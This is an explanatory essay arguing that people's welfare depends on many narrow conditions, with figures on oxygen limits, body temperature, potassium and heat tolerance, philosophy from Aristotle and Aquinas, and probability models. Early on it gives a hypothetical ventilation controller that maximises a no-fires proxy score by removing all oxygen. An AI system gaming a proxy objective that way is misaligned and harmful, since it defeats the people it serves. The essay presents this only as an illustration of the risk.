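# Why an environment can harm people in more ways than it can benefit them, and what this means for AI objectives

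## The argument and the ideas it rests on

People can live well only when many conditions are met at once, including breathable air, a bearable temperature, enough food, and other people they can trust. Each condition is met in only a limited range of circumstances. Some philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers infer that most possible states of the world would be bad for people, and that an environment can therefore harm people in more ways than it can benefit them. In AI research, this inference serves as a warning that a system pursuing a goal that omits part of what people need could do great harm, even if no one intended it.

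The oxygen in a room shows the pattern for a single condition. Ordinary air is about 21% oxygen. Under the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule for tanks, vaults and other confined spaces, *§ 1910.146* (2018), air is hazardous if it contains less than 19.5% or more than 23.5% oxygen. OSHA (2007) described the effects of too little oxygen in a letter to a company that wanted permission for much lower levels. Between 16% and 19.5%, people who exert themselves can quickly develop symptoms. Between 12% and 16%, even people at rest breathe faster, their hearts speed up, and their attention and coordination suffer. Between 6% and 10%, they vomit and may lose consciousness. Below 6%, they have convulsions, stop breathing and die of cardiac arrest.

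Too much oxygen is harmful in a different way, because it increases the danger of fire. According to *Take Care with Oxygen*, a leaflet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, fires in air with 24% oxygen start more easily, burn hotter and may be almost impossible to put out. Clothing and hair become a fire hazard at much lower concentrations than those that damage the lungs directly. *Consequences of Hyperoxia and the Toxicity of Oxygen in the Lung* gives a figure for lung damage of more than 60% oxygen for a day or longer at normal pressure.

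So the good band is four percentage points wide, out of a hundred, though this is a legal limit with a margin of safety built in. The company had asked for a floor equivalent to about 13% oxygen at sea level, and OSHA accepted that some employees could tolerate it. The agency refused because the floor would leave those employees no margin and others could not tolerate it at all. The oxygen share a person needs also depends on the air pressure and on the person. The body responds to the pressure of the oxygen it breathes in, which is the oxygen share multiplied by the total air pressure, so the same 21% delivers less oxygen on a mountain than at sea level. OSHA still lets workers who have adjusted to altitude go without breathing equipment up to 14,000 feet, provided the share stays above 19.5%.

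### The argument in five steps

A few terms make it possible to state the argument exactly. The *environment* is everything outside a person that affects how their life goes, which takes in institutions and other people as well as air and temperature. A *state of the world*, or state for short, is one complete way things could be, described by the values of many variables; the oxygen share in a particular room is one of them. A *tolerance range* is the set of values of one variable within which a person can survive or, more narrowly, live well. *Welfare* is how well a person's life goes for that person. The argument then runs:

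1. Welfare depends on many conditions in the environment.
2. Each of these conditions has a limited tolerance range.
3. So few possible states satisfy all the conditions together.
4. So a powerful process that changes the world without regard to the conditions will probably harm people.
5. So if the process is an AI system, either its objective must capture the conditions, or something must limit what the system can do.

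Steps 1 and 2 consist of factual claims, many of which biologists can check. Step 3 is closer to arithmetic, though it is weaker if the conditions tend to hold or fail together, or if people can make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another. Most of the dispute is about step 4, because it moves from what is possible to what is likely. A rare state can be the usual outcome when something steers towards it. For example, the air in rooms stays near 21% oxygen, although almost any other value is conceivable. Step 4 therefore depends heavily on the words "without regard to the conditions" and "powerful". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) applies this step to the survival of the species, under the name "human fragility".

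Step 5 uses three more terms. An AI system's *objective* is what its makers build or train it to bring about, often written as a score for the system to maximise. A *proxy* is something measurable that the objective uses in place of what people care about. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard and how widely the system searches for states that score well.

Suppose the owner of a building wants the occupants to be safe, and gives the ventilation controller a score that drops with every fire. The number of fires is a proxy for safety. If the controller can shift the oxygen share by no more than half a percentage point, it will settle at 20.5%, which is inside the legal band, and the building may even be a little safer. If it can choose any mixture of gases, a sure way to get a perfect score is to remove the oxygen, so that almost nothing burns but the occupants can't breathe. Both controllers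 have the same objective, but the second can reach more states, including some where preventing fires makes the occupants less safe.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), described a milder case in 1960, in a passage that Critch and Krueger reprint. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it months earlier. Wiener advised that when a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to step in, they should be quite sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". This advice covers both halves of step 5, getting the purpose right or keeping the ability to intervene. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, later took the first half furthest. His claim, called value fragility, is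 that even a small error in a specified set of values leads to a very bad result under strong optimisation.

### What welfare consists in

Welfare differs from moral goodness. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* article, a gift to a development charity may be morally good and good for its recipients, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces this division to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and argues that it is too narrow. Hedonism holds that welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theories hold that a life goes best for someone when it best fulfils the desires they have throughout it. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for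 people whether or not they want them.

The choice among these three views makes little difference to step 1. On all of them, oxygen is a cause of welfare rather than a part of it, because people need oxygen to stay alive and must be alive to feel pleasure, carry out plans or have friends. A hedonist, who believes that only pleasure is good for people, can still agree that pleasure depends on hundreds of conditions.

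Step 5 depends more on which theory of welfare is true. If hedonism is true, an objective that captured welfare might be short to state, even if pleasure is hard to measure. If an objective-list theory is true, the objective has to include every item on the list, and nothing in the objective would lead the system to protect an item its makers forgot.

### Aristotle and the medieval maxim

Aristotle gives an early version of the underlying idea in Book II, chapter 6 of *The Nicomachean Ethics* (about 350 BCE). He writes that "it is possible to fail in many ways" but to succeed in only one, which is why a target is easier to miss than to hit. He credits the Pythagoreans with the idea that evil belongs to the unlimited and good to the limited, and supports it with a line of verse by an unknown author.

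Aristotle held that moral virtue lies between an excess and a deficiency, as courage lies between rashness and cowardice. He took this model from the body, observing earlier in the same book that too much or too little food, drink or exercise destroys health. He also held that to feel fear or anger well is to feel it at the right time, about the right object, towards the right person, with the right motive and in the right way. A person can get four of these right and still go wrong, which is a small example of step 3.

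Two of Aristotle's qualifications also apply to the modern argument. The first is that the right amount varies from person to person. If ten pounds of food are too much for someone and two are too little, a trainer will not simply order six, which would be too little for the famous wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner. OSHA's allowance for workers used to altitude reflects the same variation. The second is that not everything has a good middle amount. There is no right amount of theft or murder, and the tolerance range for a poison likewise has an upper limit but no lower one. Aristotle's "only one way", however, is stronger than steps 1 to 3 can support, because a tolerance range contains many values and the argument only requires good states to be few.

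Medieval philosophers expressed the same thought in a maxim, *bonum ex integra causa, malum ex particularibus defectibus*, which means roughly that good comes from a complete cause and bad from particular defects. Thomas Aquinas took it from *On the Divine Names*, a work by an author known as Dionysius, whom medieval readers believed to have been a disciple of Saint Paul. Campodonico, in *"Bonum ex integra causa". Aquinas and the sources of a basic concept*, counts at least thirty-three uses of the maxim in Aquinas's writings, including one in his commentary on this book of Aristotle's *Ethics*.

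Aquinas applies the maxim most clearly in *The Goodness and Badness of Human Acts in General*, a part of his *Summa Theologiae*. He lists four respects in which an act can be good: simply as an action, in its object, in its circumstances and in its end. Someone who gives alms out of vanity does a good kind of thing for a bad end, and for Aquinas the act is then not good without qualification, because that requires all four kinds of goodness. He quotes Dionysius, who says that "any single defect is a cause of badness". In modern terms, goodness is a conjunction of the four conditions, so badness is a disjunction of their failures, which can be true in more ways. If each condition is either met or not, there are sixteen possible combinations, and the act is good without qualification in only one of them.

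Aquinas did not think the other fifteen were equally bad. A defective act keeps whatever goodness it has in other respects. His example is a blind man, who has the good of being alive but lacks the good of sight. The maxim sorts things into good and bad but doesn't measure how bad they are.

### More harms, or larger ones

"The environment can harm people more than it can benefit them" can mean two things, either of which can be true without the other. The *asymmetry of number* is the claim that more possible states of the environment, or more possible changes to it, are bad for people than good. The *asymmetry of size* is the claim that the worst harms are greater than the best benefits.

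Suppose a radio dial has 100 positions. Ninety-nine produce static, which lowers the listener's welfare by 1 point, and one produces music she loves, which raises it by 200. Most positions are bad, but the harm from any one of them is tiny compared with the benefit of the good one. Now suppose a guest with a severe nut allergy is at a buffet of 100 unlabelled dishes. Ninety-nine would each please her slightly, raising her welfare by 1 point, and one would kill her, lowering it by 1,000. Most of the dishes are good, but the harm from the bad one is far larger than the benefit of any other.

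If each woman chooses at random, the listener will almost certainly get static, but on average she gains about 1 point: (200 − 99) ÷ 100. The guest will almost certainly enjoy her dish, but on average she loses about 9 points: (99 − 1,000) ÷ 100.

Steps 1 to 4 concern how many states are good or bad. If they succeed, they establish that a careless and powerful process will *probably* do harm, but not how much. Someone could accept every step and still favour the gamble because the rare good outcomes are enormous. Someone could also reject step 3, think that good states are common, and refuse the gamble because of a single terrible one.

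### Worse than what?

When people call a state bad, they are usually comparing it with something else, which philosophers call the *baseline*. People arguing about AI use at least three baselines, often without naming them: the world today, the best achievable state, and no life at all. The last explains what negative welfare means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person in the most terrible agony, with no prospect of relief, whose life is worse for them than no life.

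Suppose welfare is 60 today, 100 at the best achievable level and 0 if there is no life. A state at 80 is bad only compared with the best achievable. A state at 40 is also worse than today, though the people in it still have lives worth living. Only a state below 0 is bad by all three standards.

The number of states that count as bad depends on the baseline, and some baselines make the asymmetry in number uninformative. If the baseline is the best achievable state, every state that falls short of it counts as bad, even in a world where people could hardly be harmed. If the baseline is today, the count depends on how good today is. Most changes to the air would hurt someone in a well-ventilated office, but many would help someone trapped in a tank at 12% oxygen. The fewest states count as bad when the baseline is no life at all.

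Theories of harm divide along related lines. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) distinguishes being worse off than before, being worse off than one would otherwise have been, and being badly off. The second is the most prominent comparative view, but it can count a failure to benefit someone as a harm. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) gives the example of Batman deciding not to buy Robin new golf clubs. Robin is worse off than he would otherwise have been, so the view counts the omission as a harm, although Batman plainly hasn't harmed him. If failing to benefit someone need not harm them, then an AI system that raised welfare from 60 to 80 when it could have reached 100 would have benefited people less than it could have, without harming them. *Some Acts Really Harm*, in which Eggleston argues against Alastair Norcross, describes Norcross's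 more radical view that an act can be worse for someone than one alternative and better than another, but there is no further fact about whether it harms them. If Norcross is right, step 4 is incomplete until someone names the alternative.

The problem is clearest with an uninhabitable planet. Nobody lives on Mars, so nobody's life goes badly there. If the Earth became like Mars, everyone now alive would die, and compared with the years they would otherwise have had, that would be among the greatest losses imaginable. But the planet would then be empty, not full of people in agony. A planet full of people in agony is also much harder to produce by accident, because people have to be alive to suffer. Its air, water, warmth and food would have to stay within the ranges people need to survive, but outside the narrower ranges they need to live well. If the conditions in step 1 are the conditions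 for staying alive, most of the states that the argument counts as bad have nobody in them.

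## How narrow the conditions for human life and welfare are

The first two steps of the argument are that welfare depends on many conditions and that people can tolerate only a limited range of each. The human body is a good place to start checking these claims because doctors have measured many of its limits.

### Limits inside the body

Conditions inside the body stay fairly steady while conditions outside it change. Physiologists call this self-regulation *homeostasis*. Walter Cannon, who coined the word, built it from the Greek for "similar" rather than "same", because the conditions do vary within a range, as Billman (2020) explains in *Homeostasis*. The main mechanism is negative feedback, which works like a thermostat. A sensor measures a variable, a comparator checks the reading against a desired value called the set point, and effectors push the variable back towards it. When blood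 pressure rises, for example, receptors in the arteries send more signals to the brainstem, which slows the heart and relaxes the blood vessels until the pressure falls. (Some AI researchers want to give machines objectives of this kind, with a target value in place of a score to maximise.)

Physiologists disagree about whether the body regulates itself toward single values, called set points. *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* challenges the idea for blood calcium and glucose. Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, describes body temperature as a balance among several responses, such as sweating and shivering, each with its own threshold. But Step 2 requires only a range, and doctors know the ranges fairly well.

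A healthy person's core temperature, the temperature of the heart, brain and other deep organs, stays within about half a degree of 37 °C, according to Paal, Pasquier and colleagues (2022) in *Accidental Hypothermia*. Below 35 °C, doctors diagnose hypothermia. Below 30 °C, about seven degrees under normal, a healthy young adult's heart may stop, and in elderly or ill people this can happen below 32 °C. The margin above normal is smaller. Human cells start to die at around 41 °C, about four degrees over normal, according to *The pathophysiological basis and consequences of fever*. In heat stroke, core temperature rises above 40 °C and the heat impairs consciousness. *Surviving a classic heat stroke/hyperthermia > 42 °C* gives death rates of up to 63.2%, even in intensive care, for classic heat stroke, which is caused by hot surroundings rather than exercise.

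None of these limits is sharp. Some people still have a pulse at a core temperature below 24 °C, and *Survival from cardiac arrest at a core temperature of 14.0 °C* (Kano, Nagama and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who survived after a machine took over their circulation.

A very small leak of potassium from the body's cells can raise the level in the blood from normal to dangerous. *Severe hyperkalemia requiring hospitalization* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2012) gives the normal level as 3.5 to 5.0 milliequivalents per litre and classes levels of 6.5 or above as severe, because they can stop the heart. About 98% of the body's potassium is inside cells. If just over 1% of the total leaked into the fluid around them and stayed there, a normal level of 4.2 would rise to about 6.5. Badly damaged muscle can release potassium in this way.

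It is harder to say how deadly a given potassium level is. An and colleagues studied 923 hospital patients with levels of 6.5 or above, and 30.7% died in hospital. But many had cancer or serious infections, and the most common cause of death was septic shock. *Severe Hyperkalemia With Cardiac Conduction Abnormalities in a 92-Year-Old Woman* describes survival as uncommon in cases as extreme as its own, with a level of 9.7. Risk varies even within the normal range. In *Potassium levels and the risk of all-cause and cardiovascular mortality*, which pools studies of people with heart and circulatory disease, the risk of death was lowest near 4.2. At 5.0, which still counts as normal, the risk of dying in hospital was 65% higher, although other illnesses may explain part of that difference too.

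Inhaled oxygen also has a narrow safe range, but it is part of the environment, whereas core temperature and blood potassium are measured inside the body. A narrow range inside the body doesn't imply a narrow range outside it, because homeostasis compensates for much of the variation in the environment. For example, someone with healthy kidneys can eat far more potassium one day than the next. The evidence for step 2 therefore has to come from how much outside variation the body can absorb, which researchers have tested most directly for heat.

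### How much heat people can endure

Marino sets out the body's heat balance as an equation:

*S = M ± R ± C ± K − E*

Here *S* is the heat the body stores, *M* is the heat it produces, and *R*, *C* and *K* are the heat it gains or loses by radiation, moving air and touching things. *E* is the heat that evaporating sweat carries away. When the air is hotter than the skin, the air warms the body, and evaporation has to do nearly all the cooling. A person is safe as long as the evaporation they need is less than the evaporation the air allows. In still, humid air, someone can sweat heavily and hardly cool down, because the sweat drips off without evaporating.

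The *wet-bulb temperature* captures much of this in one number. It is the reading of a thermometer whose bulb is covered with a wet cloth, and is roughly the lowest temperature a wet surface can reach through evaporation. It is far below the air temperature in dry air and equal to it in saturated air.

The best-known limit on the heat people can survive is theoretical. According to *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat*, Sherwood and Huber proposed that people could not survive more than six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. The body's core loses heat through the skin only when the skin is cooler than the core. At that wet-bulb temperature, evaporation can't cool even soaked skin below 35 °C, so too little heat escapes and the core warms up.

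Researchers have since looked for the limit in heated chambers, making the air progressively hotter or more humid until a volunteer's core temperature stops levelling off and keeps climbing. *Utility of the Heat Index in defining the upper limits*, a study from a Pennsylvania State University project, put 27 young, healthy non-smokers through two to six such trials each. Marino puts the chamber results at a wet-bulb temperature of about 30 to 31 °C, four or five degrees below the theoretical limit. *Heat stress vulnerability and critical environmental limits for older adults* found lower limits for older people than for young adults in every condition it tested.

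The 35 °C limit is for death within hours, while the chamber limit marks the point where the body loses control of its temperature, and death would come later, if at all. *Core temperature and heart rate at the upper limit* adds that people can sometimes settle at a new, higher core temperature just beyond that point. The chamber trials therefore undermine the idea that any wet-bulb temperature below 35 °C is safe, but they don't prove that 31 °C is lethal.

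The highest wet-bulb temperature people can tolerate also depends on how hot and dry the air is. *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity* simulated people doing light daily activity to find when their core temperature would stay below 38 °C for six hours. The limit was a wet-bulb temperature of 33.3 °C in warm, humid air but only 20.9 °C in the hottest dry air, because that air heated the body so fast. At air temperatures of 50 °C or more, their core temperature reached 38 °C within six hours at any humidity.

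The range for living well is narrower than these limits. Athletes' capacity for exercise peaks at an air temperature of 11 °C and drops sharply between 21 and 31 °C, according to *Limitations to Thermoregulation and Acclimatization Challenge Human Adaptation to Global Warming*. A healthy person resting in the shade can easily survive a dry 31 °C afternoon, but a bricklayer may not be able to do a day's work in it. The best temperature also depends on what someone is doing, since an office worker would be cold at the 11 °C that suits a runner.

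### Temperature and death in whole populations

Gasparrini, Guo and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality risk attributable to high and low ambient temperature*, studied how ordinary weather affects millions of people, whereas chamber trials expose a few volunteers to extreme conditions. They collected daily temperatures and death counts from 384 places in 13 countries, covering more than 74 million deaths between 1985 and 2012. For each place, they estimated how a day's temperature affected deaths over the following three weeks, adjusting for season, long-term trends and day of the week. They then found the temperature at which the fewest people died and counted the extra deaths at every other temperature.

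The resulting curves are roughly U-shaped but lopsided, with risk rising slowly below the safest temperature and quickly above it. Even so, cold accounted for 7.29% of all deaths and heat for 0.42%, because most days were colder than the safest temperature, including about 80% to 90% of days in temperate countries. Most of the temperature-related deaths came on mildly cold days, which are only slightly dangerous but very common. Extreme heat and cold together accounted for 0.86% of all deaths.

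This is good evidence that people do best at a particular temperature and worse when it is warmer or colder, but much weaker evidence that other temperatures are disastrous. Nearly every day in the data was warmer or colder than the best temperature, yet temperature accounted for only about one death in thirteen. Almost all weather is bad in the sense of being worse than the best achievable, but most of it does most people little harm.

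The study also shows that deaths due to temperature depend heavily on conditions other than the weather. Temperature accounted for 5% of deaths in Canada, where the places studied averaged 6.5 °C, and 11% in China, where they averaged 15.1 °C. The country a place was in explained much more of the variation between places than its average temperature or the spread of its temperatures did. Countries differ in their housing, wealth, health care and age structure, so the comparison doesn't identify a single cause.

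Other people are one of these conditions. Paal and colleagues report that in Japan, indoor hypothermia is a common problem among elderly people who have several illnesses and live alone. A relative can notice that the flat is freezing, so relatives are part of a person's environment, just as the heater is. Nobody can state the range of company people need as precisely as the range of oxygen, because company has no standard unit and people differ greatly in how much of it they want.

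### Climates people have lived in, and limits for the planet

Some researchers have tried to find the range of climates that suits people by looking at where people live. *The world's largest cities under climate change and their adaptive capacity* describes the method of Xu and colleagues (2020), who plotted the world's population against average yearly temperature and rainfall and fitted a pair of bell curves. The *human climate niche* is the set of climates where people have historically been concentrated. Lenton and colleagues later combined the niche with forecasts of climate and population. They estimated that about 40% of people, or 3.7 billion, would live outside the niche by 2100 with intermediate emissions. The share would be more than 50% with high emissions and about 28% if warming stopped at 1.5 °C.

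The niche describes where people have lived, which depends on soil, rivers, trade and history as well as climate, so it doesn't show that people outside it can't live well. The niche has also changed over time. *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal* compared models in which people's relationship to climate stayed fixed with models in which it could change, and concluded that people were already using a wider range of environments before they spread beyond Africa. The niche is better evidence that leaving familiar climates will be hard on billions of people than that they will reach a biological limit.

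*Planetary boundaries* are safe limits for nine large processes that keep the Earth stable, including the climate, the water cycle and the ozone layer. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) assesses them every year. Its *Planetary Health Check 2026* reports that seven are outside the safe range, each further than ever before: climate change, the integrity of ecosystems, land use, fresh water, nutrient flows, synthetic substances and ocean acidity. According to *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026), climate change, ecosystems, nutrient flows and synthetic substances are already in the high-risk zone.

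Human life has continued with seven boundaries crossed, so the boundaries must lie short of what people can survive. Like OSHA's oxygen limits, they leave a margin before anyone is hurt. PIK warns that going further raises the risk of large, lasting and possibly irreversible changes. The history of these limits may matter more to the argument than their exact position. People acidified the oceans as a side effect of pursuing other things, which is the pattern step 4 describes. They damaged the ozone layer in the same way, but it is recovering because governments agreed to ban the chemicals that were destroying it, as Globaïa's companion to the 2026 assessment points out.

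### Conditions with only one limit

Step 2 allows for conditions that have a limit at only one end. A poison has only an upper limit, and some goods seem to have only a lower one. Someone who knows too little to tell a safe mushroom from a poisonous one can die, but it is hard to name an amount of knowledge that would be harmful simply because it was too much. Safety from disease is similar, since a person's risk of catching malaria can't be harmfully low.

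People can still give up too much for such goods. A student may lose sleep to learn more, and a nervous patient may avoid infection by never seeing anyone. In both cases the harm comes from lacking something else, sleep or company, which has a limit of its own. Some knowledge can also hurt, as an unwelcome diagnosis does, but the harm comes from what the person learns rather than how much they know.

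One-sided conditions weaken the argument somewhat, because they set a minimum but no maximum. A process that kept making people safer from disease could never make them too safe, although it might damage other conditions along the way. A process that kept raising the temperature would eventually kill everyone, while machines, which can work in a wider range of temperatures, might keep working for some time.

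### Do clothing, housing and air conditioning widen the range?

The main objection to step 2 is that people live almost everywhere on Earth. They can live in deserts and in the Arctic because they have clothes, houses, stoves, medicine and air conditioning. According to this objection, most of the planet would be empty if the tolerance range were narrow, and the range looks narrow only if we imagine people without clothes or shelter.

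The objection is right about outdoor temperature, as the fall in heat deaths in the United States shows. *Adapting to Climate Change* (Barreca, Clay and colleagues, 2016) found that the effect on deaths of a day averaging above 80 °F (about 27 °C) fell by 75% over the twentieth century, with almost all of the fall after 1960. An earlier version of the paper (Barreca, Clay and colleagues, 2015) estimated that about 14,000 more people would have died each year if hot days had stayed as dangerous as they were before 1960.

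Barreca and colleagues found that the spread of home air conditioning explained essentially the entire fall in deaths on extremely hot days. Better access to electricity and health care seemed to make no difference to these deaths. This suggests that deaths fell mainly because the air around people was cooler, rather than because people had become better at enduring heat.

This supports the usual reply to the objection, that technology keeps the local environment within the tolerance range but leaves the range itself almost unchanged. Marino similarly points out that a body is exposed only to the air, sunlight and surfaces immediately around it, not to the planet's average temperature, and an air conditioner changes those immediate surroundings. The chamber trials also support the reply. The Pennsylvania volunteers live in a country where air conditioning is common, but without cool air their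 bodies lose control of their temperature well below the old theoretical limit.

Billman's account of homeostasis helps explain why both sides have a point. He treats putting on clothes or opening a window as a higher level of the same control system that includes sweating and shivering. Each level allows conditions to vary more at the next level out. Sweating keeps the body's core temperature steady in a warm room, and air conditioning keeps the room's temperature steady on a dangerously hot day. Technology has therefore made the tolerable range much wider when it is measured outdoors, but has hardly changed it when it is measured at the skin.

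"Almost unchanged" allows for exceptions. Bodies acclimatise to heat to some extent, and the patient with a core temperature of 14 °C survived because a machine did the work of the heart and lungs. In that case medicine extended the range of the body itself, but only for a short time and with a hospital team present.

Air conditioning also does more than prevent deaths. Barreca and colleagues estimated in the 2015 version that its arrival in American homes was worth between $83 billion and $186 billion to consumers, in 2012 dollars. Avoided deaths made up a substantial part of that sum. Much of the rest presumably came from better sleep, easier work and comfort, so air conditioning was keeping homes at temperatures that let people live well as well as survive.

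Air conditioning protects people only while they have electricity, spare parts and someone who can pay the bill. On a very hot day, a power cut can expose a household to the heat risks of 1950 within hours. Barreca and colleagues note that the spread of air conditioning will also speed up climate change, because fossil fuels are the cheapest source of energy.

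## Why many conditions together leave few good states

Even wide tolerance ranges can leave few good states if people need enough conditions at once. Suppose people need 20 independent conditions, meaning that whether one holds makes no difference to how often the others do. If each condition holds in 90% of possible states, all 20 hold together in about 12% of states (0.9^20). If each holds in only half of states, all 20 hold together in about one in a million (0.5^20).

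A long list of undemanding conditions can be as restrictive as a short list of strict ones. When each condition holds in 99% of states, 20 of them leave 82% of states good, 100 leave 37%, and 500 leave less than 1%. (All these percentages assume some way of counting states, which is itself open to dispute.)

Nobody has an agreed list of the conditions for a good human life, and the list's length would depend partly on how finely someone divided the conditions. An adequate diet could be one condition or several dozen, one for each nutrient. But dividing a condition doesn't make good states rarer. If a diet needs 30 nutrients, and each is independently available in 99% of states, an adequate diet is available in about 74% of states, whether it is counted as one condition or 30.

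### Conditions that hold or fail together

Real conditions often share a cause. A working electricity grid keeps homes warm, water running, food cold and hospitals open, so these conditions tend to hold or fail together. Suppose society functions in half of all states and has collapsed in the other half, and each of the 20 conditions holds in 90% of the functioning states and 10% of the collapsed ones. Each condition still holds in half of all states, but all 20 hold together in about 6% of states instead of one in a million.

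The milder example changes just as much. If society functions in 90% of states, and each condition holds in 99% of those and 9% of the rest, each condition still holds in 90% of states overall. But all 20 hold in about 74% of states, up from 12%. Correlation can raise this figure to at most 90%, because all 20 conditions can't hold together more often than any one of them does.

Shared causes also make complete failure more common. When the 20 conditions are independent and each holds half the time, all 20 fail in one state in a million. In the example where society has collapsed in half of states, all 20 fail in about 6% of all states.

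Conditions can also conflict. Sealing a house against the cold can trap smoke from the stove, so warmth and clean air may be harder to have together than separately. In the extreme case, 20 conditions could each hold in 90% of states but never all hold at once, if exactly two failed in every state. The 12% figure assumes that the conditions are independent, and without that assumption the share could be anything from 0% to 90%.

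### Sum, product and minimum

So far, each condition has either held or failed. But most conditions come in degrees, so it matters how they combine. Suppose each one gets a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). There are at least three simple ways to combine these scores into a score for the whole life.

One way to combine the scores is to add them or, equivalently, average them. A gain in one condition can then make up for a loss in another, as when someone accepts a longer commute for a bigger flat. Another way is to multiply them, so that a single score near zero brings the total close to zero, however high the others are. A third is to take the lowest score as the score for the whole. In farming, this rule is known as Liebig's law, after the nineteenth-century German chemist Justus von Liebig, who popularised it. A crop's growth is limited by whichever nutrient is scarcest relative to the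 crop's needs, so extra nitrogen does nothing for a field that is short of phosphorus.

| Scores on five conditions | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Four at 1, one at 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Four at 1, one at 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

A single bad failure sharply lowers both the product and the minimum but barely changes the average. Small shortfalls accumulate in the product, while the minimum depends only on the largest one. If every condition either fully holds or fully fails, the product and the minimum are equal, and the calculation for the 20 conditions above applies to both.

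Whether good states are rare depends largely on the rule for combining the scores. If the five scores are independent and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average is above 0.5 in half of states, the minimum in about 3%, and the product in fewer than one in a thousand. With 20 conditions, the average is still above 0.5 in half of states, but the minimum is above 0.5 in only about one in a million. Very high averages become rarer as the number of conditions grows, but very low averages become equally rare. Averaging therefore creates no asymmetry between good and bad states, while taking the minimum or the product creates a strong one.

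Conditions seem to combine differently in different parts of human life. No amount of food makes up for a lack of oxygen, so the conditions for survival look like a product or a minimum. Comforts are easier to trade against each other. Many needs fall in between, because people have to meet them but can do so in more than one way. They can get protein from beans or fish, and they can stay cool through mild weather or air conditioning.

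Such alternatives greatly increase the share of good states. Suppose the 20 conditions form ten pairs, and people need only one condition from each pair. If each condition independently holds in half of states, at least one condition in a given pair holds in 75% of states, and people meet all ten needs in 5.6%. This share is still small, but it is more than 50,000 times larger than the roughly one in a million when people need all 20 conditions. Step 3 is therefore strongest for vital needs that have no substitute.

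### A model of missing the best futures

In *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill apply the product rule to humanity's future. They ask how many of the futures in which humanity survives would achieve most of what humanity could have achieved. They suggest that a future's value may be the product of fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. If so, a world of happy, free clones could fall far short of the best possible future because it lacked diversity.

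In their toy model, value is the product of *N* factors, each drawn independently between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each factor averages ½. Because the factors are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages, so value averages 2^−*N*. With five factors, that is about 0.03.

Most futures in the model score below this average because a few very good ones raise it. With five factors, the median future scores about 0.009, and three quarters of futures score below 0.034. The 99.9th percentile, which Moorhouse and MacAskill treat here as the best feasible future, is about 0.48. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, and only about 1.5% of futures reach that level. Elsewhere in the essay they set the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile, which lowers the share to about 0.6%.

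In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill show how one low factor can keep a product low. They list six factors with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021. Raising the other five factors to 1 would increase the product only to 0.03, while raising the low one to 0.9 would increase it to about 0.64.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider someone who has good relationships, material comfort and everything else going well, but suffers from chronic pain or severe depression. They think this person's wellbeing might be closer to the median than to that of people who do well on every factor. This seems plausible, but it is weak evidence for multiplying the factors, because adding them would give the same result if pain had enough weight.

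The model also relies on factors that can fall almost to zero. If each of the five factors varied only between 0.8 and 1, the average future would score about 0.59, and even the worst would score 0.33. Multiplication makes good futures rare only when at least some factors can fall very low, or when there are very many factors.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are writing about missing the best futures, which is different from being harmed. They give extinction a value of 0, and every future in their toy model scores above 0, so none is worse than extinction. Their essay separately considers how to weigh bad things against good ones. A future that scores 0.03 could be much better than the world today. They question the value of one future in which a hundred billion people are all "wonderfully happy" and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. That future could miss most of the value they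 think is possible without harming anyone in it. Their model supports the asymmetry of number when the baseline is the best achievable state, but gives little information about how many states are worse than today's.

### Random changes near an optimum

People already live in one particular state, so it also matters whether a change from that state is likely to help. In 1930, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher worked out an answer for organisms, which become adapted to their surroundings in many ways at once. He compared the problem to focusing a microscope. Moving every lens a large distance at random will almost certainly blur the image, but moving them very slightly is about as likely to sharpen it as to blur it.

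In Fisher's geometric model, an organism has *n* independent traits, each with one best value. The organism is a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, and the *optimum* is the point where every trait has its best value. The organism's fitness, which is how well it survives and reproduces, depends only on its distance *d* from the optimum. A mutation moves the organism a distance *r* in a random direction, and it helps if it brings the organism closer to the optimum.

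With a single trait, any step shorter than 2*d* has a 50% chance of helping, because one of the two directions is right. With three traits, the organism sits on the surface of a sphere centred on the optimum, and a mutation helps only if it lands inside. Discover's *Genetical Theory, chapter 2* gives Fisher's formula for this case, which is equivalent to ½(1 − *r*/2*d*). For more than about ten traits, Tenaillon (2014), in *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics*, gives an approximation:

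*P*(helps) ≈ 1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*d*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls below *x* standard deviations above its mean.

The formula comes from splitting each step into two parts, one directly towards or away from the optimum and one sideways. With many dimensions, nearly all of a random step goes sideways. The part along the line to the optimum averages zero and has a standard deviation of about *r*/√*n*, which is a tenth of the step when there are 100 traits. The sideways part takes the organism further from the optimum, just as walking straight along the tangent from the edge of a round pond takes you further from its centre. To make up for this, the step has to move the organism more than *r*²/2*d* towards the optimum. Dividing that distance by the standard deviation gives *r*√*n*/2*d*, which is how many standard deviations above average the movement towards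 the optimum must be for the mutation to help.

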